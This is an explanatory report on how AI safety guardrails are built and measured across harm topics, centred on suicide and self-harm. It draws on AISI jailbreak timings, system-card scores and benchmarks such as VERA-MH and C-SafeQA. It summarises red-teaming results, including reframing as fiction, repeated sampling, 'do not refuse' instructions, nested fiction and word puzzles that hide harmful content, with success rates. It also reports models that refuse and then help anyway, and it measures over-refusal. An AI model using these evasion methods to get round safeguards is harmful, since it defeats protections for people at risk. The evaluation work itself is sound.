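# Uneven AI guardrails across harm topics, and why strict refusals on self-harm can still give way

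## What is a guardrail, and in what ways can it be strong or weak?

A guardrail is any measure inside or around an AI model that is meant to stop harmful output. Most of the models in this report are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They learn from enormous collections of human writing, some of which could help a person do harm, so developers add guardrails to make chatbots refuse requests for such help or give a safer answer.

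A model's guardrails may be strong on biological weapons but weaker on other subjects. The model may also refuse a direct request, then help with much the same thing once the user calls it research or fiction, or simply keeps talking. Researchers have studied this most closely for suicide and self-harm. Many people now turn to chatbots in a crisis, and a number of families have alleged that a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide.

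### The layers between a request and an answer

The most common guardrails are training that teaches a model to refuse and monitoring that catches harmful output before the user sees it, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. Developers usually combine these with other measures.

Safety training is the earliest guardrail and changes the model itself. In a post on how its Claude 4.5 models handle suicide and self-harm, Anthropic says it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers and so makes similar answers more likely. Anthropic decides what is appropriate partly from real people's feedback and partly from data it generates based on its own idea of Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. Training gives the model a strong tendency rather than a list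 of forbidden requests to check, so a request that differs enough from the training examples may get a different answer.

The system prompt contains standing instructions that an operator (the company running a product) gives the model before the user's first message. Users don't normally see it, but Anthropic publishes its own. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes a section on user wellbeing, under which Claude should not encourage or facilitate self-destructive behaviour, even when the person asks, and should stay alert for mental health problems that only become clear as a conversation develops.

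A company can change a prompt much faster than it can retrain a model, so companies use prompts to fix problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its September report on the tests and safeguards for Fable 5.1, describes one such fix. Reviewers noticed that the model sometimes acknowledged self-harm as something that can bring relief. Before launch, Anthropic added a line to the prompt against this, which only partly solved the problem. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, assumes that Anthropic also trains the model to follow this rule, but thinks the rule is hard to get right.

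A prompt covers only the product it belongs to. Anthropic's prompt applies on its consumer website, claude.ai, and in its phone apps. It does not automatically apply to services that other firms build on Claude through the API, the interface that lets outside software use the model. Anthropic encourages those firms to add comparable safeguards.

A classifier is a separate model, often a small one, that labels messages or answers, for example as showing suicide risk. The developer decides what happens after a label is applied. The system may block the answer, add a reminder to the conversation for the main model to read, or hand the request to a different model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards of this last kind, in which a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries on some topics instead of Fable 5. Anthropic tuned them cautiously and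 acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests, though on average they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Developers can remove outer layers like these without changing the model underneath. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable 5.2, which followed in November, is the same model as Mythos 5.2. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A claim that a model is safe on a topic is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which layers were running.

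The last guardrails are product features around the conversation. On claude.ai, a classifier checks for signs of suicidal thoughts or fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, a banner appears with ways to reach a trained professional or a helpline. Anthropic reports that the contacts are supplied by ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation with a network in more than 170 countries. The banner doesn't block any output, so it is only loosely a guardrail, but it is useful because it reaches the person whatever the model has written.

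AISI notes that some guardrail components, such as extra monitoring models, may cover only one category of request and leave others much more exposed. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, a user can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the monitoring.

### Topics, jailbreaks and tests

A harm topic is a class of harmful requests that a policy or a test treats as one group. Anthropic's standard tests use 16, which the company calls policy areas. The tester decides where one topic ends and the next begins. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic scores disordered eating separately from suicide and self-harm, but the model's system prompt covers all of them in its wellbeing section. A score for "self-harm" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which requests it includes.

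A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give output that its rules forbid. A "universal" jailbreak works across a range of malicious requests. AISI's testers, posing as attackers, found one for every system they had tested.

Reframing is simpler. The user presents a refused request again under another purpose, such as study or fiction. This takes no technical skill, and it isn't always a trick, since some users really are writing novels. A model can handle it well by considering how its answer could be used outside the story. In one of Anthropic's election tests, the request was for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places. Anthropic reports that the model worked on the scene but left out the caller's script, explaining that the script would work just as well in real life.

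A single-turn test grades a model's answer to one isolated message, while a multi-turn test covers a whole conversation, often with another model playing the user. Developers need both because a guardrail that works on the first message can weaken later. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer.

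### Three rates

At least three numbers go into a judgement of how strong a guardrail is, and each is a simple fraction.

- **Harmless response rate** = harmful requests whose answers did not assist the harm ÷ all harmful requests in the test
- **Over-refusal rate** = acceptable requests that the model declined ÷ all acceptable requests in the test
- **Appropriate response rate** = conversations in which the model behaved acceptably from start to finish ÷ all conversations in the test

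A developer wants the harmless and appropriate response rates high and the over-refusal rate low. Testers usually measure the harmless response rate with blunt requests, each sent once. They measure the appropriate response rate with multi-turn tests, many of which have a simulated user pressure the model. Testers who try to break through a guardrail often report an attack success rate instead, the share of their attempts that succeed.

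A response that includes a refusal can still be harmful, because the model may decline a request and then help anyway. Anthropic's graders marked Fable 5.1 down for answers about illegal drugs in which it refused the explicit question but then gave related practical details, even when the answer discouraged drug use.

An invented example shows how far apart the three rates can be. A model has one guardrail, which is to decline any message containing the word "suicide", and it answers everything else. A tester sends it 200 blunt harmful requests that all contain the word. The model declines all 200, so its harmless response rate is 200/200, or 100%.

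The tester then sends 200 acceptable requests on the same subject. For example, a student asks about prevention programmes, a nurse asks how to talk to a patient, and a widow asks what to tell her children. The word appears in 150 of these requests, and the model refuses all of them, so its over-refusal rate is 150/200, or 75%.

Finally, the tester runs 50 conversations in which a simulated user tries again after a refusal. In 45 of them, the user stops using the alarming word and the model assists, while in the other five the user keeps using it and the model keeps declining. The appropriate response rate is therefore 5/50, or 10%. It would be zero if the grader also expected the model to offer some support to a person in distress.

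The invented model's perfect score on blunt requests is accurate, but it depends entirely on the tester's choice of words. In those requests the listed word and the harm happen to appear together, which is often not the case elsewhere. A far better model, one that could tell a plea for help from a homework question, would also score 100%. The developer can't fix the invented model by adding more words to the list, because each new word would catch some of the reworded requests but also turn away more students and nurses.

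Real models are not this crude, but their rates can diverge too. On suicide and self-harm, with no system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.30% of the single messages that posed a potential risk and declined none of the acceptable ones. In multi-turn conversations on the same topic, it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the time (±14 points), according to Anthropic. On claude.ai, with the system prompt in place, it gave harmless answers to 100% of the risky single messages, declined 0.45% of the acceptable ones, and behaved appropriately throughout 94% of the multi-turn conversations. The system prompt closed most of the gap between single-message and multi-turn results but led to a few extra refusals.

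### What sets self-harm apart

Many guardrails exist to stop one person from using a model to hurt another. If someone asks for help with a weapon, a refusal protects the possible victims, and it hardly matters that the person asking goes away with nothing. With self-harm, the person asking may be the person at risk. A flat refusal withholds the dangerous information and then leaves that person where they were, without help and perhaps less inclined to ask anyone else. (How often refusals do such damage is an empirical question.)

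So developers set themselves two tasks. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says it aims to avoid facilitating harmful acts and also to de-escalate the situation and guide the person to real-world support. Anthropic wants Claude to respond with care and compassion while pointing people to helplines, mental health professionals, or trusted friends and family.

In the multi-turn tests Anthropic described for its Claude 4.5 models, graders check whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both over-refusing and over-sharing. A model can fall short on these points without giving away anything dangerous. For example, Fable 5.1's remarks about relief came in answers that discouraged self-harm and directed the user towards other people, but Anthropic still considers the remarks undesirable. Fable 5.1 therefore did not necessarily give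 dangerous help in the 40% of conversations it failed without its system prompt.

Nearly the same question about self-harm can come from a student, a crime writer, a doctor, a man whose brother recently died, or someone in immediate danger. Anthropic sorts its single-turn test messages on this topic into clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous groups, and the ambiguous group includes fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. The model has only the conversation as evidence and cannot verify what users say about themselves.

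In the published prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic treats weapons and self-harm differently for this reason. It instructs Claude to decline to give enabling technical details about weapons, whatever reason the user gives. Claude may answer a factual or research question about suicide or self-harm, and should close by noting that the topic is sensitive and offering to help find support if the person is struggling. But if someone has mentioned emotional distress and then asks for information they could use to hurt themselves, Claude should withhold it and address the distress instead. An ordinary-looking question can therefore get an answer in one conversation but not in another, depending on what the user wrote earlier.

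OpenAI similarly observes that a single message may seem harmless while the wider pattern, within one long conversation or across several, suggests something more concerning. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to help ChatGPT pick up such cues as they build.

A guardrail that ignored context would be hard to get around by reframing, but it would also turn away the doctor and the bereaved brother. One that uses context can serve them both, but it has to rely largely on people's unverified accounts of themselves. Those accounts may be false even when nobody is attacking the system. A person in crisis may say the question is for a story because that is easier than giving the real reason.

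## How is guardrail strength measured, and can topics be compared?

Guardrail scores for a harm topic mostly come from requests and simulated conversations written by developers or researchers, who usually have to invent the students, novelists and people in crisis they want to test. Another AI model often does the grading. A better score on weapons than on self-harm usually doesn't show that a model is safer on weapons, even though both scores are percentages.

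### From a policy to a percentage

Anthropic uses much the same test design for each new Claude model and describes it in its system cards. Testing starts with a list of policy areas, which has changed over time and now has 16 entries. According to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a topic for illegal and controlled substances, separated suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged two child-safety topics. Self-harm scores from before and after these changes therefore cover different mixes of requests.

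Each policy area then needs two sets of requests on the same sensitive subject, one harmful and one acceptable. Anthropic runs both sets in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

For multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics. A second model (Claude Opus 4.6 in the recent tests) then plays that user and tries to steer the conversation gradually towards a harmful outcome. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 describes an election test with twelve scenarios, such as targeting voters by psychological profile. Each scenario runs ten times with different personas and conversation lengths, for a total of 120 conversations. A simulated user can adapt when the tested model answers in an unexpected way, whereas a fixed script would stop making sense. However, the test is harder to repeat than a script, because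 no two models face exactly the same conversation.

Then someone has to grade the answers. For conversations, the grader applies a rubric (a written marking scheme) specific to the topic. The test's designers choose how strict the grading is, and stricter grading lowers the score even if the model hasn't changed. In a new test on influence operations, meaning covert campaigns to sway public opinion, Anthropic counts partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful even if the model doesn't finish the task. It also describes its single-turn grading as deliberately conservative, so that it can see more kinds of failure.

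The last step is averaging across topics, which can hide a weakness in one of them. Suppose a test has the same number of harmful requests on each of 16 topics, and a model's harmless response rate is 99.5% on 15 of them but only 80% on the other. Its overall rate is 98.3%, which doesn't reveal that the model assisted with one in five requests on that one topic.

Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time monitoring. The scores therefore measure the trained model, either alone or with the claude.ai system prompt.

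### Why a score depends on its test

Anthropic warns of its multi-turn results that "scores should not be compared across categories", because each topic has its own rubric. The rubrics can differ a good deal in what they count as failure. VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Its rubric covers whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation, and respects the limits of what an AI can do.

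*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) had clinicians apply this rubric to simulated conversations with three chatbots. The most common serious failure was not establishing whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Clinicians chose "high potential for harm" for this reason in 53% of their ratings on asking about risk. In the ratings on AI limits, they chose it only 3.7% of the time because a chatbot had shared information about possible suicide methods. A rubric for biological weapons would have little equivalent to the first failure, since it would not penalize a model for failing to ask about the user's state of mind. A self-harm score of 60% and a weapons score of 90% may therefore measure quite different things.

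The failures also differ in severity. One usable answer about a biological weapon could do more harm than dozens of clumsy answers to grieving people, but an appropriate response rate counts each failed conversation once. A model could therefore score higher on weapons than on grief and still pose more danger on weapons.

Scores are also hard to compare across topics because the tests may not be equally difficult. Anthropic's experts write different tactics for each topic, and it would be hard to make a simulated user exactly as persistent about elections as about self-harm, or even to define equal persistence. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.1 system card that its pre-release tests on sensitive conversations are typically very long and close to a "worst case". The testers fill the earlier turns with undesirable answers from past models, then see how the new model responds. A low score on such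 a test partly reflects the choice of hard conversations and doesn't estimate how often ordinary users encounter failures.

Blunt tests have the opposite problem. SimpleSafetyTests, by Vidgen and colleagues, consists of 100 direct requests on severe harms such as self-harm, violence and illegal activity. A classifier marks each answer safe or unsafe. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* record has results for 81 models and lists the test as saturated, meaning scores are so close to the top that it no longer separates good models from better ones. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional failures, because a model that failed on 3% of requests like these would still have almost a 5% chance of passing all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048).

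Developers respond by writing harder tests. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic added experimental, more difficult requests alongside the standard ones. This leaves some room for scores to improve, but it also makes a topic's score depend on how recently someone made its test harder. On elections, Claude Opus 5 gave harmless answers to all 300 single harmful requests and behaved appropriately in 91% of the multi-turn conversations, with no system prompt in either case. Elections can therefore look like a strong topic or a slightly weak one, depending on the test.

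For disordered eating, the Opus 5 card describes what Anthropic's experts found when they reviewed multi-turn conversations, but it gives no percentage. The experts noticed, for instance, that the model often added up calories while trying to persuade a user that undereating was serious, which goes against the advice of eating disorder specialists. A ranking of topics by multi-turn score would leave out disordered eating.

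### Which comparisons survive

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate is a good measurement of the quantity it stands for.

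Their main example of the first condition is a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their own jailbreak succeeded 89% of the time and an older one only 31%. The two percentages measure different things, because the older method got one answer per harmful request, while the new one got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. With that many tries, an attack that works 1% of the time will work at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

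Chouldechova and colleagues then showed that repeating a harmful request can often work without a jailbreak. They sent 160 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model, up to 50 times each, with its settings adjusted to vary the answers more. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so even this comparison is rough, but the jailbreak may have added very little.

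Those 160 requests also illustrate the second condition. Chu and colleagues wrote ten for each of 16 topics. They reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often on political activities, over 80% of the time, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests and found one that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly fine. The adult content topic, which also had a very high success rate, included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Much of the apparent weakness therefore came from models answering requests they had no reason to refuse.

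Their paper is about comparing systems and attack methods, and doesn't discuss comparing topics. The same conditions apply to topics, but they are harder to meet because different topics involve different requests by definition, whereas two models can at least be given the same requests and marked the same way.

Two kinds of comparison are much more reliable. Different models can be compared on a single topic if the requests, marking and number of tries are the same. A single model can also be compared under two conditions, such as the same requests sent bluntly and then reframed as fiction, or the same test with and without a system prompt. For example, Fable 5.1's score on self-harm conversations rose from 60% to 94% with the claude.ai prompt. The rubric was the same, and the difference is far too large to be chance.

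Even a comparison between models can be unreliable if the test changes. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5 an overall harmless response rate of 98.51% on claude.ai, about the same as Opus 5's 98.54%. In the later Fable 5.1 card, Fable 5's rate is 99.54%, while Opus 5's is still 98.54%. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates of its tests. Fable 5's failure rate fell by about two thirds between the two cards, which turned a near tie with Opus 5 into a clear lead. Comparing models within one card is safer than combining scores from several.

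*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a model from Poor to Excellent on each of twelve hazards, including suicide and self-harm. Most of the grades depend on how the model compares with a reference system on the same hazard. This partly corrects for differences in difficulty, because the reference system should also do worse when the requests are unusually hard. But a grade of "Good" on two hazards means only that the model is roughly as good as the reference on both, and the reference may be much weaker on one of them.

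### How well can a model grade another model?

A judge model makes two kinds of mistake: it misses harmful answers and it flags harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect on the attack success rate:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failed attacks it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, making the second look much less safe only because the judge errs differently on its answers. The judge catches 76% of the successes against the first system and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. The researchers also point to a real case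 in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

The same could easily happen between topics. Working instructions for a weapon are probably easier to recognise than a reply that validates someone's despair a little too warmly, so a judge may miss more failures on self-harm than on weapons.

In the VERA-MH study, Bentley and colleagues compared a judge model's ratings with clinicians' ratings on this subject. They generated 90 conversations by having three chatbots each talk to ten simulated users, each played in turn by three different models. Six licensed clinicians scored the conversations with a rubric, with three clinicians rating each one without knowing which chatbot it came from. The judge model then applied the same rubric.

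The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82). The main judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81 (0.75 to 0.87), and the three other judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. A majority view smooths out individual quirks, so GPT-4o's higher score doesn't mean it was better than the clinicians. When Bentley and colleagues counted GPT-4o as one more rater, agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

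The judges were worse at catching the most harmful answers. The clinicians' majority view was "high potential for harm" in 106 cases, and the judges caught between 82 and 90 of them, or 77% to 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall agreement but caught the fewest, while GPT-5.2 caught the most with slightly lower agreement. A developer who chooses a judge by overall agreement could therefore choose the one that misses the most of these cases.

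The agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the clinicians' majority view also varied with the chatbot. It was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o itself and 0.71 for conversations with Gemini 3. GPT-4o may rate its own answers too favourably, but the clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o, so its conversations may have been easier to grade. Each figure comes from only 30 conversations. Still, Chouldechova and colleagues warn about this kind of variation, and Bentley and colleagues recommend pooling the results of several judges.

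The clinicians disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time. In their most common disagreement, one clinician chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm" for the same behaviour, so no judge could have matched them all. They also had doubts about the simulated users, typically rating them 4 out of 5 for how realistically they presented as people with mental health concerns and 3 out of 5 for how realistically they wrote. Each simulated user had instructions on how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' rating of that openness matched the instructions only 37% of the time. Tests of how chatbots handle a guarded person may therefore often have used someone who didn't seem guarded. The clinicians and the researchers all worked at Spring Health, a mental health company, and the researchers say that updated versions of VERA-MH will need external validation.

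### How many conversations are enough?

Fable 5.1 scored 60% on self-harm conversations with no system prompt, against 54% for the earlier Mythos 5, and Anthropic gives both scores a margin of 14 points. If that margin is a simple 95% interval, it follows this formula, where p is the score and n is the number of conversations:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 60% with a margin of error of 14 points implies about 47 conversations (n = 1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 0.14²). Because the published margin is rounded, anything from 44 to 50 would fit. The formula also works for the election test, where the number of conversations is known. A score of 88% on 120 conversations gives a margin of 5.8 points, and the Opus 5 card lists 6.

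Fable 5.1's 6-point lead over Mythos 5 is too small to show that it is better on this topic. The margin of error on the difference between two independent scores is larger than the margin on either score. Here it is √(14² + 14²), or about 20 points, so the lead is compatible with Fable 5.1 being anywhere from 26 points better to 14 points worse. If each model had 50 conversations, the lead would be a difference of three passes, 30 against 27. Anthropic would need roughly 520 conversations per model before a 6-point gap exceeded its margin.

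The same results show this noise. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their extra safeguards, which Anthropic leaves out of this test, yet one scored 58% and the other 54%.

The true uncertainty may be larger still, because the formula treats every conversation as independent. Ten runs of one scenario are likely to produce similar results, and a model that mishandles the scenario once may mishandle it most of the time. Fifty conversations from five scenarios would therefore be weaker evidence about self-harm in general than fifty conversations from fifty scenarios.

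Even a large test can have too few requests per topic to give precise results for each one. HarmBench, a widely used 2024 test by Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours across seven broad topics, an average of about 73 each, and no separate topic for self-harm. Chu and colleagues used ten requests per topic, so a single answer moves a topic's score by ten percentage points, and a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

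AIR-Bench 2024, by Zeng and colleagues, is a much bigger test with the same problem. Rather than invent their own list of topics, they took 314 narrow ones from government regulations and company policies. The models they ranked are long out of date, but it was an unusually thorough attempt to map where refusals were strong and weak. Its 5,694 requests came to only about 18 per topic, so a score of 60% on one topic has a margin of error of about 23 points.

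## How uneven are guardrails from one topic to another?

AISI found that one model's guardrails took about 30 times as long to break for biological misuse as for other topics. Noise alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, but the result only compares biology with everything else. When tests divide harm into more specific topics, the ranking of topics by guardrail strength depends heavily on how the testers ask, which guardrails are running and what counts as a failure.

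### Hours for biology, minutes for other topics

AISI times how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. An attack counts only if it reliably draws out forbidden answers that are nearly as accurate as those a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his AISI team's work, Davies (2025) says the team looks for attacks that would keep working through a harmful project involving many exchanges with the model, rather than ones that get a chatbot to say something toxic once.

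The timings come from three separate comparisons, and two of them happen to include a ten-minute result.

| What was compared | What stayed the same | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | Topic: biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Biological misuse and other topics | The model | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
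| Recent models from different developers | Topic: biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

Only the comparison within one model shows how guardrails vary by topic, because AISI's comparison of two models released six months apart tested both on the same topic, biological misuse. Breaking the earlier model's safeguards took ten minutes because the tester could use an attack that was already public, whereas the later model required a new one.

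Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". It depends partly on what the attackers already know. The ten-minute attack had already been published, and without that, breaking the same model might have taken hours. Similarly, someone with a copy of the seven-hour attack may need only minutes to use it. The times are also for experts, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

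Still, a 30-fold gap would remain large even with substantial errors in the times. If the true times were half as long for biology and twice as long for the other topics, biology would still have taken more than seven times as long.

Davies gives a single attack time for all the other topics together, so the result doesn't show whether, for instance, fraud is better protected than self-harm. Attack time would be an odd measure for self-harm anyway, since the person at risk is usually in distress and having an ordinary conversation, and few such people spend hours looking for a reusable attack.

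Davies's figure of five hours applies only to the biological requests that the developer had set out to block, not to all biological misuse. AISI also found that coverage was uneven within topics, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

AISI's timings cover models released up to October 2025, and at least one developer has since heavily protected a second topic. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has classifiers for cybersecurity as well as biology. Its system card describes tests by Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to attack those safeguards. The testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to get working attacks on publicly known software flaws. They found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by combining its answers with the work of a weaker model.

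Another company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker that sought answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 "dual-use" ones (useful for both attack and defence). It got useful information on only two questions, both dual-use.

These results suggest that the ten-minute figure for "other topics" is a poor guide to cybersecurity on this newer model. They don't show that cybersecurity is better protected than biology, because AISI's five hours measured time to success, while the 74 hours covered several tasks and ended without a universal jailbreak.

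Guardrails are also uneven within cybersecurity, in this case by design. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic considers searching compiled programs more typical of attackers, although it acknowledges that some people do it for legitimate reasons. A tester who used only source code would find almost no guardrail.

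### Where Claude's answers fall short

Anthropic's standard tests divide harm into 16 topics. The Fable 5.1 card gives separate single-turn scores for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. The harmless response rates below are for the models with no system prompt.

| Model | All 16 topics | Child safety | Suicide and self-harm | Disordered eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.90% | 99.30% | 95.69% |
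| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 100% | 99.28% | 96.89% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.95% | 98.80% | 97.07% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 100% | 99.34% | 97.88% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 100% | 99.67% | 97.88% |

Fable 5.1 had the lowest overall rate of harmless responses among the five models. Without a system prompt, it assisted with about one harmful request in 19. With the claude.ai prompt, its rate of harmless responses rose to 99.53%, and it assisted with about one harmful request in 200.

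Fable 5.1's harmless response rate is 1.67 percentage points lower than Opus 5's, averaged over 16 topics. Anthropic attributes most of that gap to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the topics counted equally, Fable 5.1 would have to score more than 13 points below Opus 5 on illegal substances for that topic to cause more than half the gap (0.5 × 1.67 × 16 ≈ 13.4). Its harmless response rate on illegal substances would then be below 87%, compared with 99.90% on child safety.

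Anthropic names the topics where Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5, but these aren't necessarily its weakest topics. Disordered eating is one of them, and Fable 5.1 scored 95.69% on it, which is above its own average. Some of the 13 topics without a published score must therefore be weaker than disordered eating.

The weakness on illegal substances also depends on which answers Anthropic considers unacceptable. The graders marked down one answer in which the model refused to give an injection dose but then described how to inject more safely. Services for drug users give this kind of advice to people who will inject anyway. A more lenient grader would pass many such answers, and the guardrails on illegal substances might then look about average.

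Anthropic says it saw the same pattern in earlier releases. Its card for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, again reports a slightly lower single-turn rate than Opus 5's, mainly because of illegal substances. But Anthropic only added that topic to its tests in April 2026, so no score from before then could have shown it as the weak spot.

Multi-turn tests point to different topics. With no system prompt, the model behind Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 in conversations about tracking and surveillance, biological weapons, and violent extremism. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. The two models' cards, published in the same month, each describe changes from an earlier model, so they don't show which topic is weakest overall.

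Biological weapons are among Fable 5.1's weaker results in Anthropic's tests, although AISI found biology very hard to attack. Both findings can be true because AISI attacks systems with their safeguards in place, while Anthropic leaves the extra safeguards out of these tests. A model may become easier to persuade on biology while the classifiers around it still protect the complete product well.

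The gap between model and product is probably much smaller for self-harm. The helpline banner on claude.ai doesn't change the model's answer, so the answer's safety depends almost entirely on the trained model and its system prompt. The system prompt raised Fable 5.1's appropriate response rate by 34 points on self-harm, compared with 16 points on child safety (from 84% to 100%).

Over-refusals vary much less by topic. With no system prompt, Fable 5.1 declined no acceptable requests on any of the 16 topics. On claude.ai it declined 0.34% of them overall, with rates of 0.17% on child safety, 0.45% on self-harm and zero on disordered eating. These differences are too small to show that the model is more cautious about one topic than another.

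### Plain requests and disguised ones

A Chinese test called C-SafeQA shows how much the wording of a request can change the result (*Who Judges the Judges?*, 2026). Yang, Huang and colleagues built it from a private safety policy, which they divided into 269 specific risks under seven broad topics. They wrote one question and one statement for each risk, giving 538 plain requests. They then altered these in 21 ways, such as putting them inside a story, translating them or hiding the harmful content in a puzzle, which produced another 8,877 requests.

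Yang and colleagues had four large Chinese models (Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5) answer every request once. They switched off extended reasoning and, wherever they could, ran the models without external guardrails. Three other AI models labelled each answer safe, unsafe or disputed, and a fourth reviewed any disagreements. Human experts checked a sample, ranging from 20% of the answers on which the three models agreed to 80% of those on which all three gave different labels.

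Depending on the model, between 0.93% and 3.35% of answers to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 11.68% to 30.05% of answers to the altered requests. The four models therefore look well protected on the plain requests and poorly protected on the altered ones, even though the underlying risks are the same in both sets.

Some alterations to the requests worked far better than others. In the researchers' combined counts for all four models, instructions not to refuse led to unsafe answers about 6% of the time, and placing the request inside several layers of fiction did so about 16% of the time. Two kinds of word puzzle that hid the harmful content succeeded about 70% and 91% of the time. The puzzles used only requests written as statements, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

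The size of the effect depends partly on how Yang and colleagues define "unsafe". They count an answer as unsafe if it reproduces forbidden content, even when the model was only translating or decoding it. A model that completes a puzzle without recognizing the forbidden phrase it has spelled out therefore counts the same as one that knowingly gives useful instructions, though the two failures would matter very differently to anyone trying to prevent harm.

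C-SafeQA applies the same set of alterations to each of its 269 risks, producing 33 altered requests per risk. This avoids a common problem in comparing topics, where one topic's guardrails look weaker merely because its requests were disguised more effectively.

But plain requests produce very few failures to rank topics by. The safest model's unsafe rate of 0.93% on 538 requests is about five answers, and the least safe model's 3.35% is about 18. Across seven topics, that averages less than one failure per topic for the safest model and between two and three for the least safe, so one or two different answers could reorder the whole list.

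The altered requests provide plenty of failures, roughly 1,000 for the safest model and 2,700 for the least safe, but the results depend on the 21 alterations the researchers chose. If puzzles disguise one topic especially well and fiction does the same for another, a test with more puzzles and fewer stories could rank the topics differently.

The choice of judge could also change the order. Yang and colleagues used the altered requests to test seven automated safety judges and found that their reliability varied by topic. All seven also missed more unsafe answers when the request was a word puzzle. Outsiders can read the published requests and answers but not the private policy, so they can't easily check whether some requests didn't deserve a refusal, like many of Chu and colleagues' political requests.

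### Does any ranking of topics hold?

With no system prompt, all five Claude models in the table above scored higher on child safety than on suicide and self-harm, and lowest of the three on disordered eating. (Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so this is four distinct models.) On claude.ai, disordered eating again came last for all four models available there, but the other two topics scored within about a tenth of a point of each other, and their order varied.

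Chance probably doesn't explain the 3.6-point difference between Fable 5.1's scores on self-harm and disordered eating, since the margin of error on that difference is about one point. The more serious problem is that all the models answered requests from the same test. If Anthropic wrote harder requests about disordered eating, every model would do worse on them, and the order of topics would be just as consistent across models. Agreement between models therefore can't show whether the guardrails are weaker or the requests are harder. Testers could learn more by having a second team write new requests on the same topics and checking whether the order stayed the same.

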